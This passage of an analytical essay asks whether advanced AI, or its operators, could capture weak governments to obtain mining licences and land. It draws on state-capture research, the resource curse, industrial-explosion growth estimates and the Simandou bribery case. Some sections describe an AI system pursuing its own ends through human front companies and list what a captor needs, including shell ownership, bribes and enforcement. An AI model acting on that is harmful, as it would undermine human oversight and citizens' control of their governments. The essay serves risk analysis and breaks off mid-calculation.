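# Could advanced AI acquire land, permits and minerals by capturing weak governments?

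## What capturing a state means, and why advanced AI would need land, permits and minerals

State capture is a kind of corruption in which private or political actors shape laws, appointments or other state decisions, legally or illegally, for their own gain and at the public's expense. Natural resources attract state capture because governments control who may use them. In most countries a company needs the state's permission to open a mine, dam a river or build a power station, so a single official's approval can be worth a lot of money.

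People who study advanced AI have also come to consider state capture. By advanced AI they mean, roughly, systems able to do most work that a skilled person can do at a computer, including long projects with little supervision. Some of them expect such systems to lead to very fast construction of factories, power stations and mines, which would require a lot of land, electricity, permits and minerals. An AI system, or the people who run one, might try to get these by capturing a government with weak institutions, meaning that its courts, legislature, regulators and civil service cannot reliably make powerful people follow the rules.

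### Four ways to get a mining licence

Suppose a company wants to mine copper under a range of hills. The country's mining law caps each licence at 50 square kilometres, requires the ministry to hold an auction, and requires an inspector to visit the site before anyone digs.

The company can lobby. Its director openly argues to the minister that a copper mine on so small an area can't be profitable, and after a debate in which farmers and rival firms also speak, parliament raises the cap for everybody. Or the company can pay the inspector to sign the form without leaving the office. This is administrative corruption, in which the payment changes how an official applies the rule but not the rule itself. Or the company can finance the president's election campaign and see its own lawyer become minister of mines. The new minister issues a decree that exempts "strategic" deposits from auction,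 then awards the hills to the company. This is state capture, and the award may be legal under the new decree.

Finally, the company can hire soldiers to overthrow the president and install a government that signs whatever the company wants. But this can make a mining licence less valuable, because its value depends on how banks, metal buyers and foreign courts view the government behind it. A captor therefore usually wants the state to keep working and looking legitimate.

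Hellman and Kaufmann, two of the researchers who introduced the concept of state capture, distinguish it from administrative corruption in *State Capture in Transition*, a 2018 submission to South Africa's state capture inquiry. In their account, a payment amounts to capture when it shapes the law itself, whatever the size of the bribe or the rank of the official. A firm that pays a politician a large sum for an exemption from a regulation is still engaged in administrative corruption.

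A broader definition suits resource deals better. *State Capture*, a 2025 paper by Saunders and Malone for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, defines capture as individuals or groups having enough influence or control over state institutions that these use public power for the captors' private interests, at the expense of the public interest. The captors may be inside the state, outside it or abroad. They may capture all or part of a presidency, a court or a single agency. Their methods, some of them legal, include bribes, campaign money and the promise of a job after public service.

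The breadth of the 2025 definition matters because officials often grant mining rights at their own discretion, without open competition. A president who uses existing powers to grant a friend copper mining rights changes no law. Under Hellman and Kaufmann's test, that looks like administrative corruption at most, but it can be capture under the 2025 definition if the friend has real power over the president's decisions.

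A broad definition of capture is also vague. Saunders and Malone concede that capture can be hard to tell from rough party politics, competitive business or customary gift-giving. Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, suggests a stricter standard of proof, taken from research on regulators who serve the industries they oversee. An accuser has to show that a company meant to bend a decision, and how it did so. Evidence that the company profited from a decree proves little, since policies often have effects that nobody planned.

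Ideas about who captures states have changed too. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) described a "capture economy" in the former Soviet bloc in which the captors were firms. Kaufmann recalls in *State Capture Matters* (2024) that economists had tended to see firms as "takers" of the rules, and the new idea was that powerful firms could be "shapers". Political scientists later added presidents and parties as captors. Dávid-Barrett cites Hungary under Viktor Orbán, where politicians appear to have driven the capture, and Russia, where oligarchs captured the privatisation process and Vladimir Putin then used his office to decide which of them would go on benefiting. Kaufmann now stresses that private and state captors often collude. An outsider who wants a mine may therefore not need to capture the state if a ruling family has already done so and is open to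 a partner.

The method of capture depends on how strong a state's institutions are. Ismail (2025) argues in *Varieties of state capture* that where rules are binding, a captor has to rewrite them or replace the people who apply them, and both leave visible evidence. Where rules exist mainly on paper, elites bypass the institutions and strike private deals, which outsiders find hard to detect or verify. Weak institutions should therefore make a licence easier to get. They may also make it worth less, because a state that cannot hold a company to the law may not be able to protect the company's licence from the next claimant.

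### Why software would need a mine

An AI model runs on chips, which sit in buildings that need constant power. While its needs are small, an operator (the person or company that owns, runs or directs the system) can rent the chips, buildings and power from others. Acting at scale in the physical world requires more, because robots need factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) compares the parts of a humanoid robot to those of a car: metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. The motors need metal from smelters, and the smelters need power stations and mines. A mine needs a concession, which is a government grant of the right to use a defined area for a set time.

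How much of this an advanced AI would want, and how soon, depends on whether the "industrial explosion" argument holds. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, argues that once machines can do all physical work, robot factories can build more robot factories. Because of this feedback loop, the supply of human workers would no longer limit growth. The note divides the process into three stages.

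In the first stage, AI directs human labour, so no new robots are needed. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and the AI system monitors what they do, advises them in real time and replans whole factories around them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold.

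The second stage is the fully autonomous factory, measured by how long the stock of robots takes to double. The last doubling took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the future doubling time in two ways. The first starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital it used. If all that value became new capital, the stock would double in roughly two years, or in a year or less if superhuman management raised productivity. The second estimate is based on how soon a robot pays for itself. A $100,000 robot that works around the clock at twice the average pace does about $240,000 of work a year, so it earns back its price in five months. But new robots soon need new factories, which would be extremely expensive to build in weeks. Accounting for this raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human brainwork then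 lower it to about one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar payback calculation without the correction for factories and gets a doubling time of months.

The third stage is nanotechnology, machines small enough to copy themselves in days or weeks. The evidence is an analogy with fruit flies, which have simple brains and can double their numbers in days. This stage is by far the weakest part of the argument, but no claim about mining licences depends on it.

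Even the one-year figure is uncertain. An appendix to the same note concludes that the initial doubling time is likely "a few years". The calculations in *The Industrial Explosion* also assume that people reinvest all output, as its authors acknowledge in an internet forum discussion of the paper. Today's economy reinvests about a fifth of its output. If that continued, each doubling would take about five times as long.

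Binder's estimate rests on better data. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining used to make aluminium. Binder takes the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, replaces the workers with robots and chips, and applies a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself. Output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If half the output goes to people instead of new machinery, doubling takes 20 months. The agreement with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate makes both somewhat more credible, but the two are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their factory calculation.

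That is the speed of an automated economy once it exists. Getting there takes longer, and the second part of Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, begins with a simple model of the start. Investors divert a share *s* of national output into a fully automated sector. That sector reinvests all it makes and grows at rate *g*, and it needs *k* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output. It matches the size of the old economy after *T* years, where

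*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

*T* depends only weakly on *s*, because *s* sits inside a logarithm. *T* is about five years if *s* is 13 per cent of output, roughly what the United States now spends on structures, equipment and housing, and about twelve years if *s* is 0.1 per cent. If the model is anywhere near right, an operator could begin with a small enclave and without a large country's backing, provided that the enclave could keep buying what it lacked and nobody stopped it from spreading. In a fuller model that treats each industry separately, energy output doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two. Electricity is slow because the industry is already big and needs so much capital to expand.

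### Would permits slow it down?

One objection is that the supply of ore and permits does not double every year. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a new mine normally takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility study, another 1.8 years for planning and environmental permits, and 2.6 years more for construction and setting up production. The commenter added that mines have to be built where the minerals are, unlike robot factories, which can go almost anywhere.

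The authors replied that robots could start many mines at once. If each mine takes three years, an economy that doubles yearly can open eight times as many in each three-year round as in the one before. They also asked how much of the delay was red tape, and noted that their post "assumes no human bottlenecks to simplify". On resources in general, they argue from history that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or dug deeper. Binder agrees. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output in his tables, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow the economy. Oil is the only resource he expects to run truly short.

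These are good answers about cost, but they barely address permission. An input that makes up 1 per cent of output can still stop production of the other 99 per cent if nobody is allowed to extract it. An honest official who has refused a permit will not grant it for any amount of money.

Binder has a separate reply about regulation, which bears on weak governments. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a 2026 interview, he accepts that rules will slow the build-out but argues that competition makes restraint unstable. If one American state forbids the robots, the factories will be built in a neighboring one, and if the great powers all abstain, the profits will tempt some other country. "Someone would say yes," he says. The argument works better for factories than for ore deposits, which can't be relocated. It also doesn't explain how a government comes to agree. A government that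 weighs an offer in public and accepts it because the country will gain is bargaining, however unusual the investor, but it has been captured if the people who accept the offer are serving the investor.

All of this shows what could happen if machines took over nearly all work. One forum user, who reposted the interview by Moorhouse (2026), thought Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, but the threat from capture doesn't depend on a full explosion. An operator who wanted ten times today's computing power would already be asking governments for sites and electricity.

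### Who the captor would be, and what a captor needs

Davidson and Hadshar write that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI control of new physical infrastructure. AI "capturing a state" can refer to two different dangers, and the evidence is more relevant to one than to the other.

In one, the captors are human. An operator uses AI to do the work a captor's staff does today, such as studying the officials, drafting the decree, structuring the payments and managing the press. A person still makes the decisions, takes the profits and can go to prison. The history of state capture is direct evidence about this danger because the only change is that the staff work is cheaper and perhaps better.

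In the other, an AI system pursues its own ends and uses people or companies as fronts, who may not know whom they serve. Software cannot hold a mining licence in its own name, so a person or company has to hold it, and that holder may sell the mine, talk to the police or stop answering. Past cases offer only analogies to this danger, from captors who also had to hide behind others.

Either kind of captor, wanting the copper hills, would need much the same things:

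- Information about the ground and about the people: what the ore is worth, who signs, who can block the signature, and what each of them wants.
- Money for fees, gifts and campaigns, and then for the mine itself.
- Access to the few people who decide. Many investors pay an intermediary for this, a person or firm that stands between them and the official.
- Trust, because no court will enforce a bribe. The official must believe that the favour will arrive and that the other side will keep quiet about it for years.
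- A legal owner, usually a company, to hold the concession. Behind the company stands its beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. Dávid-Barrett describes an industry of lawyers, accountants and banks that helps the corrupt disguise what they do and move the proceeds through offshore havens where ownership is hard to trace.
- Enforcement, meaning guards, police, courts or a foreign tribunal that will make the right hold against rivals, against villagers who live on the hills, and against the government itself. Once the company has sunk its money into a pit that it cannot move, the next president can ask for a great deal more.

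## What research on state capture and the resource curse has found

Economists have measured how much private firms shape the state and what they gain from it. There is more research on how income from oil and minerals affects governments. These studies are the best general evidence on whether an outsider could capture a weak government and how the money might affect that government afterwards, though they were not about advanced AI.

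### What captor firms bought

The first systematic measurement of state capture came from a survey of businesses in the summer of 1999. Interviewers working for the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development questioned owners or senior managers of nearly 4,000 firms in person, across 22 countries of the former Soviet bloc. The national samples were small, with 125 to 150 firms in most countries, 250 each in Poland and Ukraine, and 550 in Russia (Hellman and Kaufmann, *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, 2001).

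The interviewers asked firms how much six practices had affected their business: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal court decisions and commercial court decisions; the misuse of central bank funds; and illicit gifts to parties and election campaigns. Hellman and colleagues used the answers to sort the countries into two groups. In the high-capture group, which included Russia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan, Bulgaria and Latvia, more than a quarter of firms reported a significant effect.

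The low-capture group included advanced reformers such as Hungary, Estonia and Slovenia, but also Belarus and Uzbekistan, which had barely reformed. Hellman and colleagues suggest that private business in the unreformed countries was too small, and the government too dominant, for firms to capture much.

Managers also said whether their own firm had made private payments to influence the content of laws, decrees or regulations. Hellman and colleagues call the firms whose managers said yes "captor firms". They trust this measure more than the first, because managers describing the sale of votes were partly guessing about what other firms did. Captor firms were a minority in every country.

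In high-capture countries, firms that paid to shape the law grew more than twice as fast as other firms, Hellman and Kaufmann report, and were more than five times as likely to say that their property rights had become more secure. Everyone else lost out, and the business sector as a whole grew at somewhat less than half the rate of the low-capture countries, a loss of about ten percentage points over three years. In low-capture countries, firms that paid to shape the law did worse than their competitors, so buying laws seems to have helped firms only where officials already regularly sold them.

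The typical captor was a new private firm. Large state-owned firms had kept their influence from communist times and could shape the rules without paying. New private firms lacked those ties, and those whose property the state protected poorly were almost twice as likely to become captors as those with better protection. An AI operator in a poor country would probably resemble these new firms, with plenty of money, few connections and good reason to doubt the courts.

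These results may not apply elsewhere, because the survey covers one region in an unusual decade when governments were handing out property and rewriting their laws. Managers also had reasons to lie about bribes, and firms' growth may have come before their political influence, since a fast-growing firm has more money to spend on politicians. A study of Russia's regions gives some independent support. According to Kaufmann, Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev (2005) counted the regional laws that gave named firms special treatment between 1992 and 2000, instead of relying on what managers said. They too found large gains for the favoured firms. Firms without political power suffered, as did small business and the regions' ability to collect tax.

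Neither method shows how completely a single captor could control a state. Hellman and colleagues point out that one powerful monopolist might capture a state more completely than many weaker firms bidding against each other, but a survey would count that monopolist as one captor. This is a serious gap here because a rich AI operator in a small country might well face no rival bidder.

### Why rich countries look worse on capture than on corruption

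The 1999 survey measured only capture by firms that buy officials, so it missed presidents who used the state to enrich their friends. Kaufmann's State Capture Index includes both kinds of capture and covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2022. No survey of firms spans that many countries and years, so he built the index from 19 existing variables, grouped into three equally weighted parts.

The part on the rule of law uses five ratings from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that asks experts to score their countries. These ratings measure corruption in the legislature, courts, executive and media, and the high court's lack of independence. The part on policy and political access uses six more, on matters such as vote buying, the disclosure of campaign donations, and whether public spending goes to everyone or to particular groups. The third part, the "enabling environment", combines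 four World Bank governance indicators with four measures of how much income and wealth the richest 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent hold. Kaufmann converts each part to a percentile rank and averages the three, so that 0 means the least capture and 100 the most.

For 78 of the 172 countries, the capture result differs by at least ten points from the country's rank on an ordinary corruption measure. Rich countries as a group still look better than poor ones, but the gap is smaller than on the corruption measure. The United States and Chile rank much worse on capture than on corruption.

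Kaufmann's explanation is that corruption measures mostly pick up bribes and stolen funds, which people can be asked about in surveys. Where courts work, bribery is risky, so a powerful firm does better to get the law changed and then obey it. This is plausible, and it would mean that strong institutions push captors towards legal methods but don't eliminate capture. But part of the result comes from how he built the index. Inequality figures make up a sixth of it, so a country with a very rich elite scores worse whether or not that elite controls anything. And because the index consists of ranks, rich countries can look worse without having become more captured.

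Corruption ratings are among the index's inputs, so it is not fully independent of what Kaufmann compares it with. He also warns that capture is not directly observable and that differences of less than five to eight points mean little. The index still helps show that capture is not permanent. Scores rose or fell by ten points or more in 61 countries over the period, and Armenia's rose sharply and then fell a long way.

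### Oil and the survival of autocrats

A resource rent is the income from a natural resource beyond the cost of extracting it, where that cost includes a normal profit. The resource curse is the claim that these rents tend to harm a country's growth or government under certain conditions. The conditions matter a lot because the average effect is weak. In *The Natural Resource Curse*, Frankel (2012) plotted four decades of growth against mineral and fuel exports and found a slightly negative relationship, with almost as many successes as failures.

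The evidence of political harm is firmer, but mainly for oil and gas. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last, helps set off violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries, and increases corruption. Among countries that were autocracies in 1960 or at independence, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become a democracy by 2008. An analysis pooling 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil reduces democracy.

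Ross writes that petroleum is the only mineral consistently linked to less democracy and worse institutions, though gemstones and some other minerals are linked to civil war. This may be partly because few researchers have looked closely at copper, iron or cobalt. Applying findings about oil states to mining concessions therefore goes beyond the evidence.

Some political scientists doubt the oil result as well. Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data from 1800 to 2006 and found no tendency for countries to become less democratic after their oil income rose. They argued that oil and autocracy are linked because of other things that oil states have in common, or perhaps because autocrats are quicker to drill.

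Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that Haber and Menaldo had tested the wrong claim. The usual hypothesis is that a high *level* of oil income keeps autocrats in power, and a short-term *change* in income may not have that effect. They also argued that the effect began only after oil-producing countries nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Foreign companies had taken most of the rents until then, but afterwards the money went to the countries' rulers. When Andersen and Ross added a single variable marking the years after 1980, they found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil held democracy back.

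Ross's account needs some caution because he is a party to this dispute. Frankel, an outsider, describes him as "chastened by the skeptics" and sees the later starting date as a retreat. A cut-off chosen after seeing the data is always somewhat suspect. But Ross cites a later study by Wright and colleagues (2015) that found the same break, with oil deterring transitions between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979. They also showed that part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis had left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that never became democratic. Ross also cites evidence that oil companies avoid badly governed countries, so the idea that autocrats drill more appears to be wrong. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing countries.

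If Andersen and Ross are right, a ruler's hold on power depends less on having oil in the ground than on who collects the rent. The oil companies of the 1950s did little to entrench local rulers, and the same might be true of an AI operator that kept nearly all the profit from a mine, whereas one that shared generously with the treasury could entrench the ruler a lot.

### Producing or grabbing

In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik propose a model in which the same mine can enrich one country and impoverish another, depending on what ambitious people there choose to do for a living.

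In the model, a country has *N* entrepreneurs. Each either produces, by running a modern firm, or grabs, by spending all their time trying to get a share of the resource rent *R*. The quality of institutions, λ, is the ratio of a producer's share of the rent to a grabber's. Grabbers get all the rent when λ = 0, but grabbing brings no advantage when λ = 1, so nobody grabs.

If *n* entrepreneurs produce, the rest grab, and the payoffs are:

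Grabber: *G* = *R* / (*N* − *n* + λ*n*)

Producer: π(*n*) + λ*G*

Here π(*n*) is the profit from running a firm. It rises with *n*, because each modern firm adds to the demand for what the others sell. Everybody produces if λ is at least

λ* = *R* / (*R* + *N*π(*N*))

When institutions fall below that threshold, some people grab. The threshold rises with *R*, so a country with more resources needs better institutions to prevent grabbing.

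In a made-up example, 100 entrepreneurs each earn $3 million from production when all of them produce, a mine yields $100 million in rents, and institutional quality is λ = 0.3. Each producer also gets $1 million of the rents, for a total of $4 million. Someone who switched to grabbing rents would get about $3.3 million, so nobody does. If the rents double to $200 million, producers would make $5 million each, but the first grabber would make $6.7 million, so people start to leave production. Suppose each departure reduces the remaining firms' profits by $10,000 each. The switching stops when about 32 people are grabbing, and everyone then makes about $3.8 million, less than the $4 million they made before the rents doubled.

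In simpler models of grabbing, the extra effort uses up the whole windfall, leaving the country no better or worse off than before. In this model the country ends up worse off, because each producer who leaves production also leaves the remaining producers with fewer customers.

The model was not built for AI, but it implies a risk from AI. An operator that paid large rents to a government would raise *R*, and if its machines also undersold local firms, π would fall. Both changes raise the threshold, so institutions that had coped with an ordinary mine might fail.

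Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 87 countries. They measured growth per head from 1965 to 1990, resources by the share of primary exports in national income in 1970, and institutions by an index from 0 to 1. The index averages ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that the government breaks its contracts. Allowing for initial income, openness to trade and investment, they estimated that

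effect of resources on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, scored 0.30, which gives an effect of about −9.7. At that level, an extra tenth of national income from primary exports would be associated with growth almost one percentage point lower each year, enough to leave the economy about a fifth smaller after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. Norway scored 0.96, which gives an effect close to zero (+0.4). The curse disappears at a score of about 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached, all of them rich.

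That threshold is high enough to exclude Botswana, the usual example of a poor country that managed its diamonds well, which scored 0.70. But the threshold is lower for minerals. When Mehlum and colleagues counted only mineral production instead of all primary exports, the two figures became −17.71 and +29.43, which puts the threshold at about 0.60. Botswana passes that comfortably, as do Chile and Malaysia. For minerals, then, institutions seem to matter more, and a country may not need institutions as good as Norway's to benefit.

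The estimate is not very robust. Without the African countries, the interaction between resources and institutions falls to 11.0 and is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. Better institutions may also be partly a result of growth, not only a cause of it. Mehlum and colleagues respond by pointing to related work that isolates the part of institutional quality that growth could not have caused. In one version of that work, the signs stayed the same but some results were no longer significant. The model also treats institutions as fixed. *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), by the same three economists, considers what happens if resources also damage institutions, and concludes that badly governed countries would then suffer a "double resource curse".

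### Does the money itself corrupt?

Comparisons between countries have not settled whether resource wealth weakens institutions. Some researchers find that countries with more resource wealth tend to have worse institutions, while others, including Alexeev and Conrad, find that most of the harm disappears once they account for the higher incomes that oil brings. Comparisons within a single country are more convincing, because the places being compared share the same laws, courts and history.

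In Brazil, federal grants to municipalities jump when the population passes certain thresholds, so two towns of nearly the same size can receive quite different sums. Brollo and colleagues (2013) compared such towns and, according to Ross, found that 10 per cent more money raised the corruption that federal auditors detected by 10 to 12 percentage points. Candidates for mayor in the better-funded towns also had less education. Because the money came from grants rather than mining, the result suggests that windfalls do harm whatever their source, which makes it more relevant to AI.

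Knutsen and colleagues (2017), in *Mining and Local Corruption in Africa*, linked about 90,000 survey respondents to the locations of some 500 industrial mines. Mines tended to open in places that were less corrupt than average, but people living nearby paid more bribes after the mines opened. This is rare evidence about mines rather than oil, but it concerns petty bribery, a form of administrative corruption, and does not show that mining companies control ministries.

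Ross describes several other studies with similar findings. After prospectors found oil in São Tomé and Príncipe, households reported more corruption in many public services. In India's mining regions, high mineral prices helped candidates with criminal records win elections. In Brazilian towns that received oil revenue, reported spending on public services rose, but much of the money went missing.

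### When a government can live without taxes

The most common explanation for oil's political effects is the rentier state, a state funded mainly by resource rents or other outside income rather than by taxes on its people. Ross (2013) traces the modern use of the term to Hossein Mahdavy in 1970. In 1987, Hazem Beblawi defined it more precisely with three conditions: foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people take part in producing it.

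Outside income lets a ruler cut taxes, and people who pay little tax make fewer demands. It also gives the ruler money for jobs, subsidies and favours, which can buy off those who still object. Cross-country tests give only fragile support for this mechanism, partly because governments hide their resource revenue. The best evidence that paying less tax reduces people's demands is a field experiment by Paler (2013) with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia's Blora district. Villagers whom Paler led to think of public money as tax were more willing to monitor their officials than those who thought of it as a windfall.

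Two works from 2025 extend this reasoning to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states have looked after their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI does the work and generates the revenue, states need people less, and people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, compares such an economy to an oil state. It argues that once labour no longer produces the wealth, powerful people and institutions lose their reason to invest in anyone else.

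Both works are about whole economies that run on AI. A weak government could reach a similar position much earlier if a single operator paid it enough. Suppose a government collects $1 billion a year in taxes, and an operator offers $500 million a year for land, a dam and a mine run mostly by machines. The deal would meet all three of Beblawi's conditions, and it would meet the last one better than most oil fields do. It might also be lawful, with all the money going into the treasury. The effect on citizens would be the same whether the operator was a company using AI or an AI system acting through a company.

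Payments from an AI operator could make a government less dependent on its citizens, but this might take time and might not last. Ross suggests that if only lasting revenue strengthens autocrats, this may be because rulers need several years of money to build the agencies that distribute it. One study in Brazil found that oil windfalls helped mayors for only one election. A government that stopped taxing its people would also depend heavily on the operator, which would give the operator leverage, at least until its money was sunk in the dam and the mine. An operator that feared losing them would then have reason to extract minerals quickly. According to Frankel, oil companies sped up extraction in the 1950s and 1960s when they foresaw nationalisation.

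A rentier state can pay its army with oil money, but it also still needs soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* concern a future in which machines can do these jobs too. If an operator only pays rent, the state no longer needs taxpayers but still needs people to do these jobs.

The contrast between Norway and Congo, two countries with great natural wealth and opposite fates, proves very little about the resource curse, though popular accounts often use it. In the data that Mehlum and colleagues used, Norway's output per worker in 1965, before it had any oil income, was already more than ten times that of Congo (listed as Zaire). Over the following decades, Norway invested 32.5 per cent of its output and Congo 5.2 per cent. The two countries also differed in their colonial history, neighbours and wars. Any of these differences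 could explain the outcome without any reference to taxes.

The regression across 87 countries is better evidence than a comparison of two, but it has a milder form of the same problem because every country above the main threshold was rich. The case for the rentier mechanism therefore rests mostly on the Blora study and a few similar ones. These show that people watch tax money more closely than windfalls, but not that a government would stop responding to its citizens if it stopped taxing them.

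### The cases nobody hears about

Much of the detailed evidence on capture comes from cases that ended badly for the captor. In a study that Kaufmann describes, for example, Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora (2017) showed how Tunisia's rules on who could enter an industry favoured 220 firms belonging to President Ben Ali's family. They could identify these firms because a revolution had overthrown Ben Ali and the new government had confiscated them.

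This selection bias distorts the evidence in more than one direction. The known cases leave out captors who were never caught, so they probably make capture look riskier and cruder than it is. A bribe leaves a bank record that a prosecutor can find, while a promise of a job in five years may leave no evidence. The known cases also leave out approaches that officials immediately turned down, and there may be many more of those. Without both groups, nobody can calculate a success rate.

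Whether a country's scandals come to light also depends on whether journalists, independent judges or foreign prosecutors can pursue them. Ismail expects elites in the states with the weakest institutions to strike private deals that outsiders can hardly detect, so these states may appear least often among known cases.

Researchers have found some ways around this. The 1999 survey sampled firms at random, so it didn't depend on a scandal coming to light. Fisman (2001), whose method Kaufmann also describes, studied share prices in Indonesia when rumours spread that President Suharto was ill. Companies close to him lost more value than others, which suggests that investors thought a large part of those companies' worth came from the connection. This method doesn't require a confession or a trial. But methods like these give only totals and averages. Evidence of how a captor reached a minister,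 paid him and held on to a mine comes mostly from court files, leaked documents and public inquiries, which describe the captors who got caught.

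## Guinea: the Simandou iron ore licences

Simandou, a 110-kilometre range of hills in south-eastern Guinea, holds one of the world's largest deposits of high-grade iron ore. BSG Resources (BSGR), the mining company of the Israeli billionaire Beny Steinmetz, obtained the rights to the northern half of the range in December 2008. It paid the state nothing for them, and less than 17 months later it agreed to sell 51 per cent of its Guinean business to the Brazilian miner Vale for $2.5 billion. A newly elected government cancelled the rights in 2014. Two arbitral tribunals and the Swiss courts have since found that BSGR obtained the rights through bribery, which BSGR denies.

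The fullest account is *BSG Resources Limited v. Republic of Guinea* (2022), the award of a three-member tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states. The tribunal had contracts, bank transfers, FBI recordings and testimony from several former mines ministers. The ministers testified for Guinea, so their accounts of private meetings warrant more caution than the documents.

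### How BSGR got the northern blocks

The Anglo-Australian company Rio Tinto had held permits at Simandou since 1997. It was supposed to give up half the area when it extended them in 2002, but it kept all four blocks, and in 2006 it received a 25-year concession. Guinea therefore had a defensible reason to take back two blocks, but it did not have to give them to BSGR.

BSGR wanted those blocks from the start. On 1 December 2005 its go-between, Frédéric Cilins, asked President Lansana Conté for Simandou at a meeting that Mamadie Touré, one of Conté's wives, also attended. Conté telephoned his mines minister, who said Rio Tinto already had it. Conté still let BSGR survey the hills in the presidential helicopter, which landed on Rio Tinto's concession. In February 2006 BSGR accepted permits to the north and south of the range, including an area called Zogota. It also got a written promise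 of first refusal if any part of Simandou became available.

That month BSGR signed an agreement to pay success fees to Pentler, a shell company in the British Virgin Islands in which Cilins held shares. The fee for blocks 1 and 2 was $4.5 million. Pentler promised a total of $4.5 million to three local intermediaries, including Touré's half-brother, and gave Touré a third of its shares.

Ahmed Kanté, who became mines minister in 2007, turned BSGR down because Rio Tinto held the blocks and BSGR had not shown that it could explore the land it already had. He testified that when he repeated this to Conté in December 2007, the president turned to a woman beside him and said he had told her to keep out of mining. The next day the prime minister introduced her to Kanté as the president's fourth wife and asked him to solve her problem.

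Kanté rejected another application on 10 July 2008. On 28 July Conté signed a decree withdrawing Rio Tinto's concession. Kanté lost his job in August, in the tribunal's view apparently because of his resistance. On 9 December Kanté's successor took blocks 1 and 2 from Rio Tinto and granted them to BSGR. Conté died later that month.

BSGR changed no law, so under Hellman and Kaufmann's narrow test this was administrative corruption. It comes closer to the broader definition of capture, because the president's household helped a private company override the responsible ministry. But BSGR had bought help with a decision and did not control the state. One minister held the company off for a year, and Touré's influence ended when her husband died.

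### A bribe with written contracts

Touré and BSGR put their deal in writing. In a contract dated 27 February 2008, BSGR promised $4 million for blocks 1 and 2, half for Touré's company Matinda and half for "persons of good will" who helped. A second contract, signed the next day, gave Matinda 5 per cent of the blocks.

In August 2009 Touré signed a paper accepting $4 million in full settlement. In June 2010, weeks after the Vale deal, she disowned that paper and served BSGR with a legal notice demanding that it honour the 2008 contracts. The ICSID tribunal thought she may have discovered what Vale was paying. BSGR replied that the contracts were forgeries and that she was trying to extort money.

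In agreements dated 3 August 2010, Pentler nonetheless promised her a further $5.5 million, plus another $5 million in two instalments, due after two and four years if business in Guinea went smoothly. She agreed to keep the arrangement secret and not to go to court without Pentler's consent. Delaying part of the payment was a sensible way to keep her quiet, but each new promise added to the written record of the arrangement.

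Touré moved to Florida, where the FBI began to investigate her and she agreed to cooperate. She wore a hidden microphone when Cilins met her at Jacksonville airport in March and April 2013 and offered her money to destroy the contracts. He pleaded guilty to obstructing justice and served two years in prison. According to *Switzerland* (2023), a report by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, Cilins told her on the recordings that he was acting for Steinmetz but has since denied it. The ICSID tribunal concluded that Steinmetz had sent him.

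The money passed through accounts in Israel, the Bahamas, Switzerland and the United States. ICIJ, another journalists' consortium, used the Swiss indictment to describe an invoice for Caterpillar engines, a $500,000 yacht rental and a sale of Romanian land, all of which prosecutors called fictitious. Prosecutors wrote that banks and lawyers had provided services that enabled the scheme, but did not charge them.

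BSGR has called the corruption allegations "entirely baseless" and the evidence "fabricated", according to Global Witness's *Guinea's "deal of the century"*. Steinmetz's lawyer said that he never paid Touré anything, and disputed that she was Conté's wife at the time. Asher Avidan, who ran BSGR's business in Guinea, testified that he was in Israel on the days he supposedly signed the 2008 contracts. The ICSID tribunal did not believe him, partly because the log of Steinmetz's private plane contradicted his account of the trip home.

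A separate tribunal in London, which heard Vale's claim against BSGR, could not decide whether a pair of contracts promising Touré payments over Simandou was genuine. The ICSID tribunal appointed forensic experts, who found no evidence of forgery in the February 2008 contracts. The tribunal's main finding is more convincing because it was fairly strict about proof. It refused to accept, on Touré's word alone, that Avidan had given her $1 million in cash, and it found too little evidence that BSGR had given the president two Land Cruisers.

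### The price of the bribe and the price of the mine

The tribunal found that Touré received at least $9.42 million between August 2009 and May 2012. Wire transfers and cheques account for $5.23 million of this, and the finding on the rest relies on annotated copies of an email between two of the intermediaries. *Anti-Corruption 2026* (Micheli, Huber et al., 2026) reports a similar figure, $8.5 million, from the Swiss case.

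Vale agreed to pay $2.5 billion but handed over only $500 million before the deal collapsed. The ratios are therefore

against the headline price: $9.42 million / $2.5 billion = 0.38 per cent

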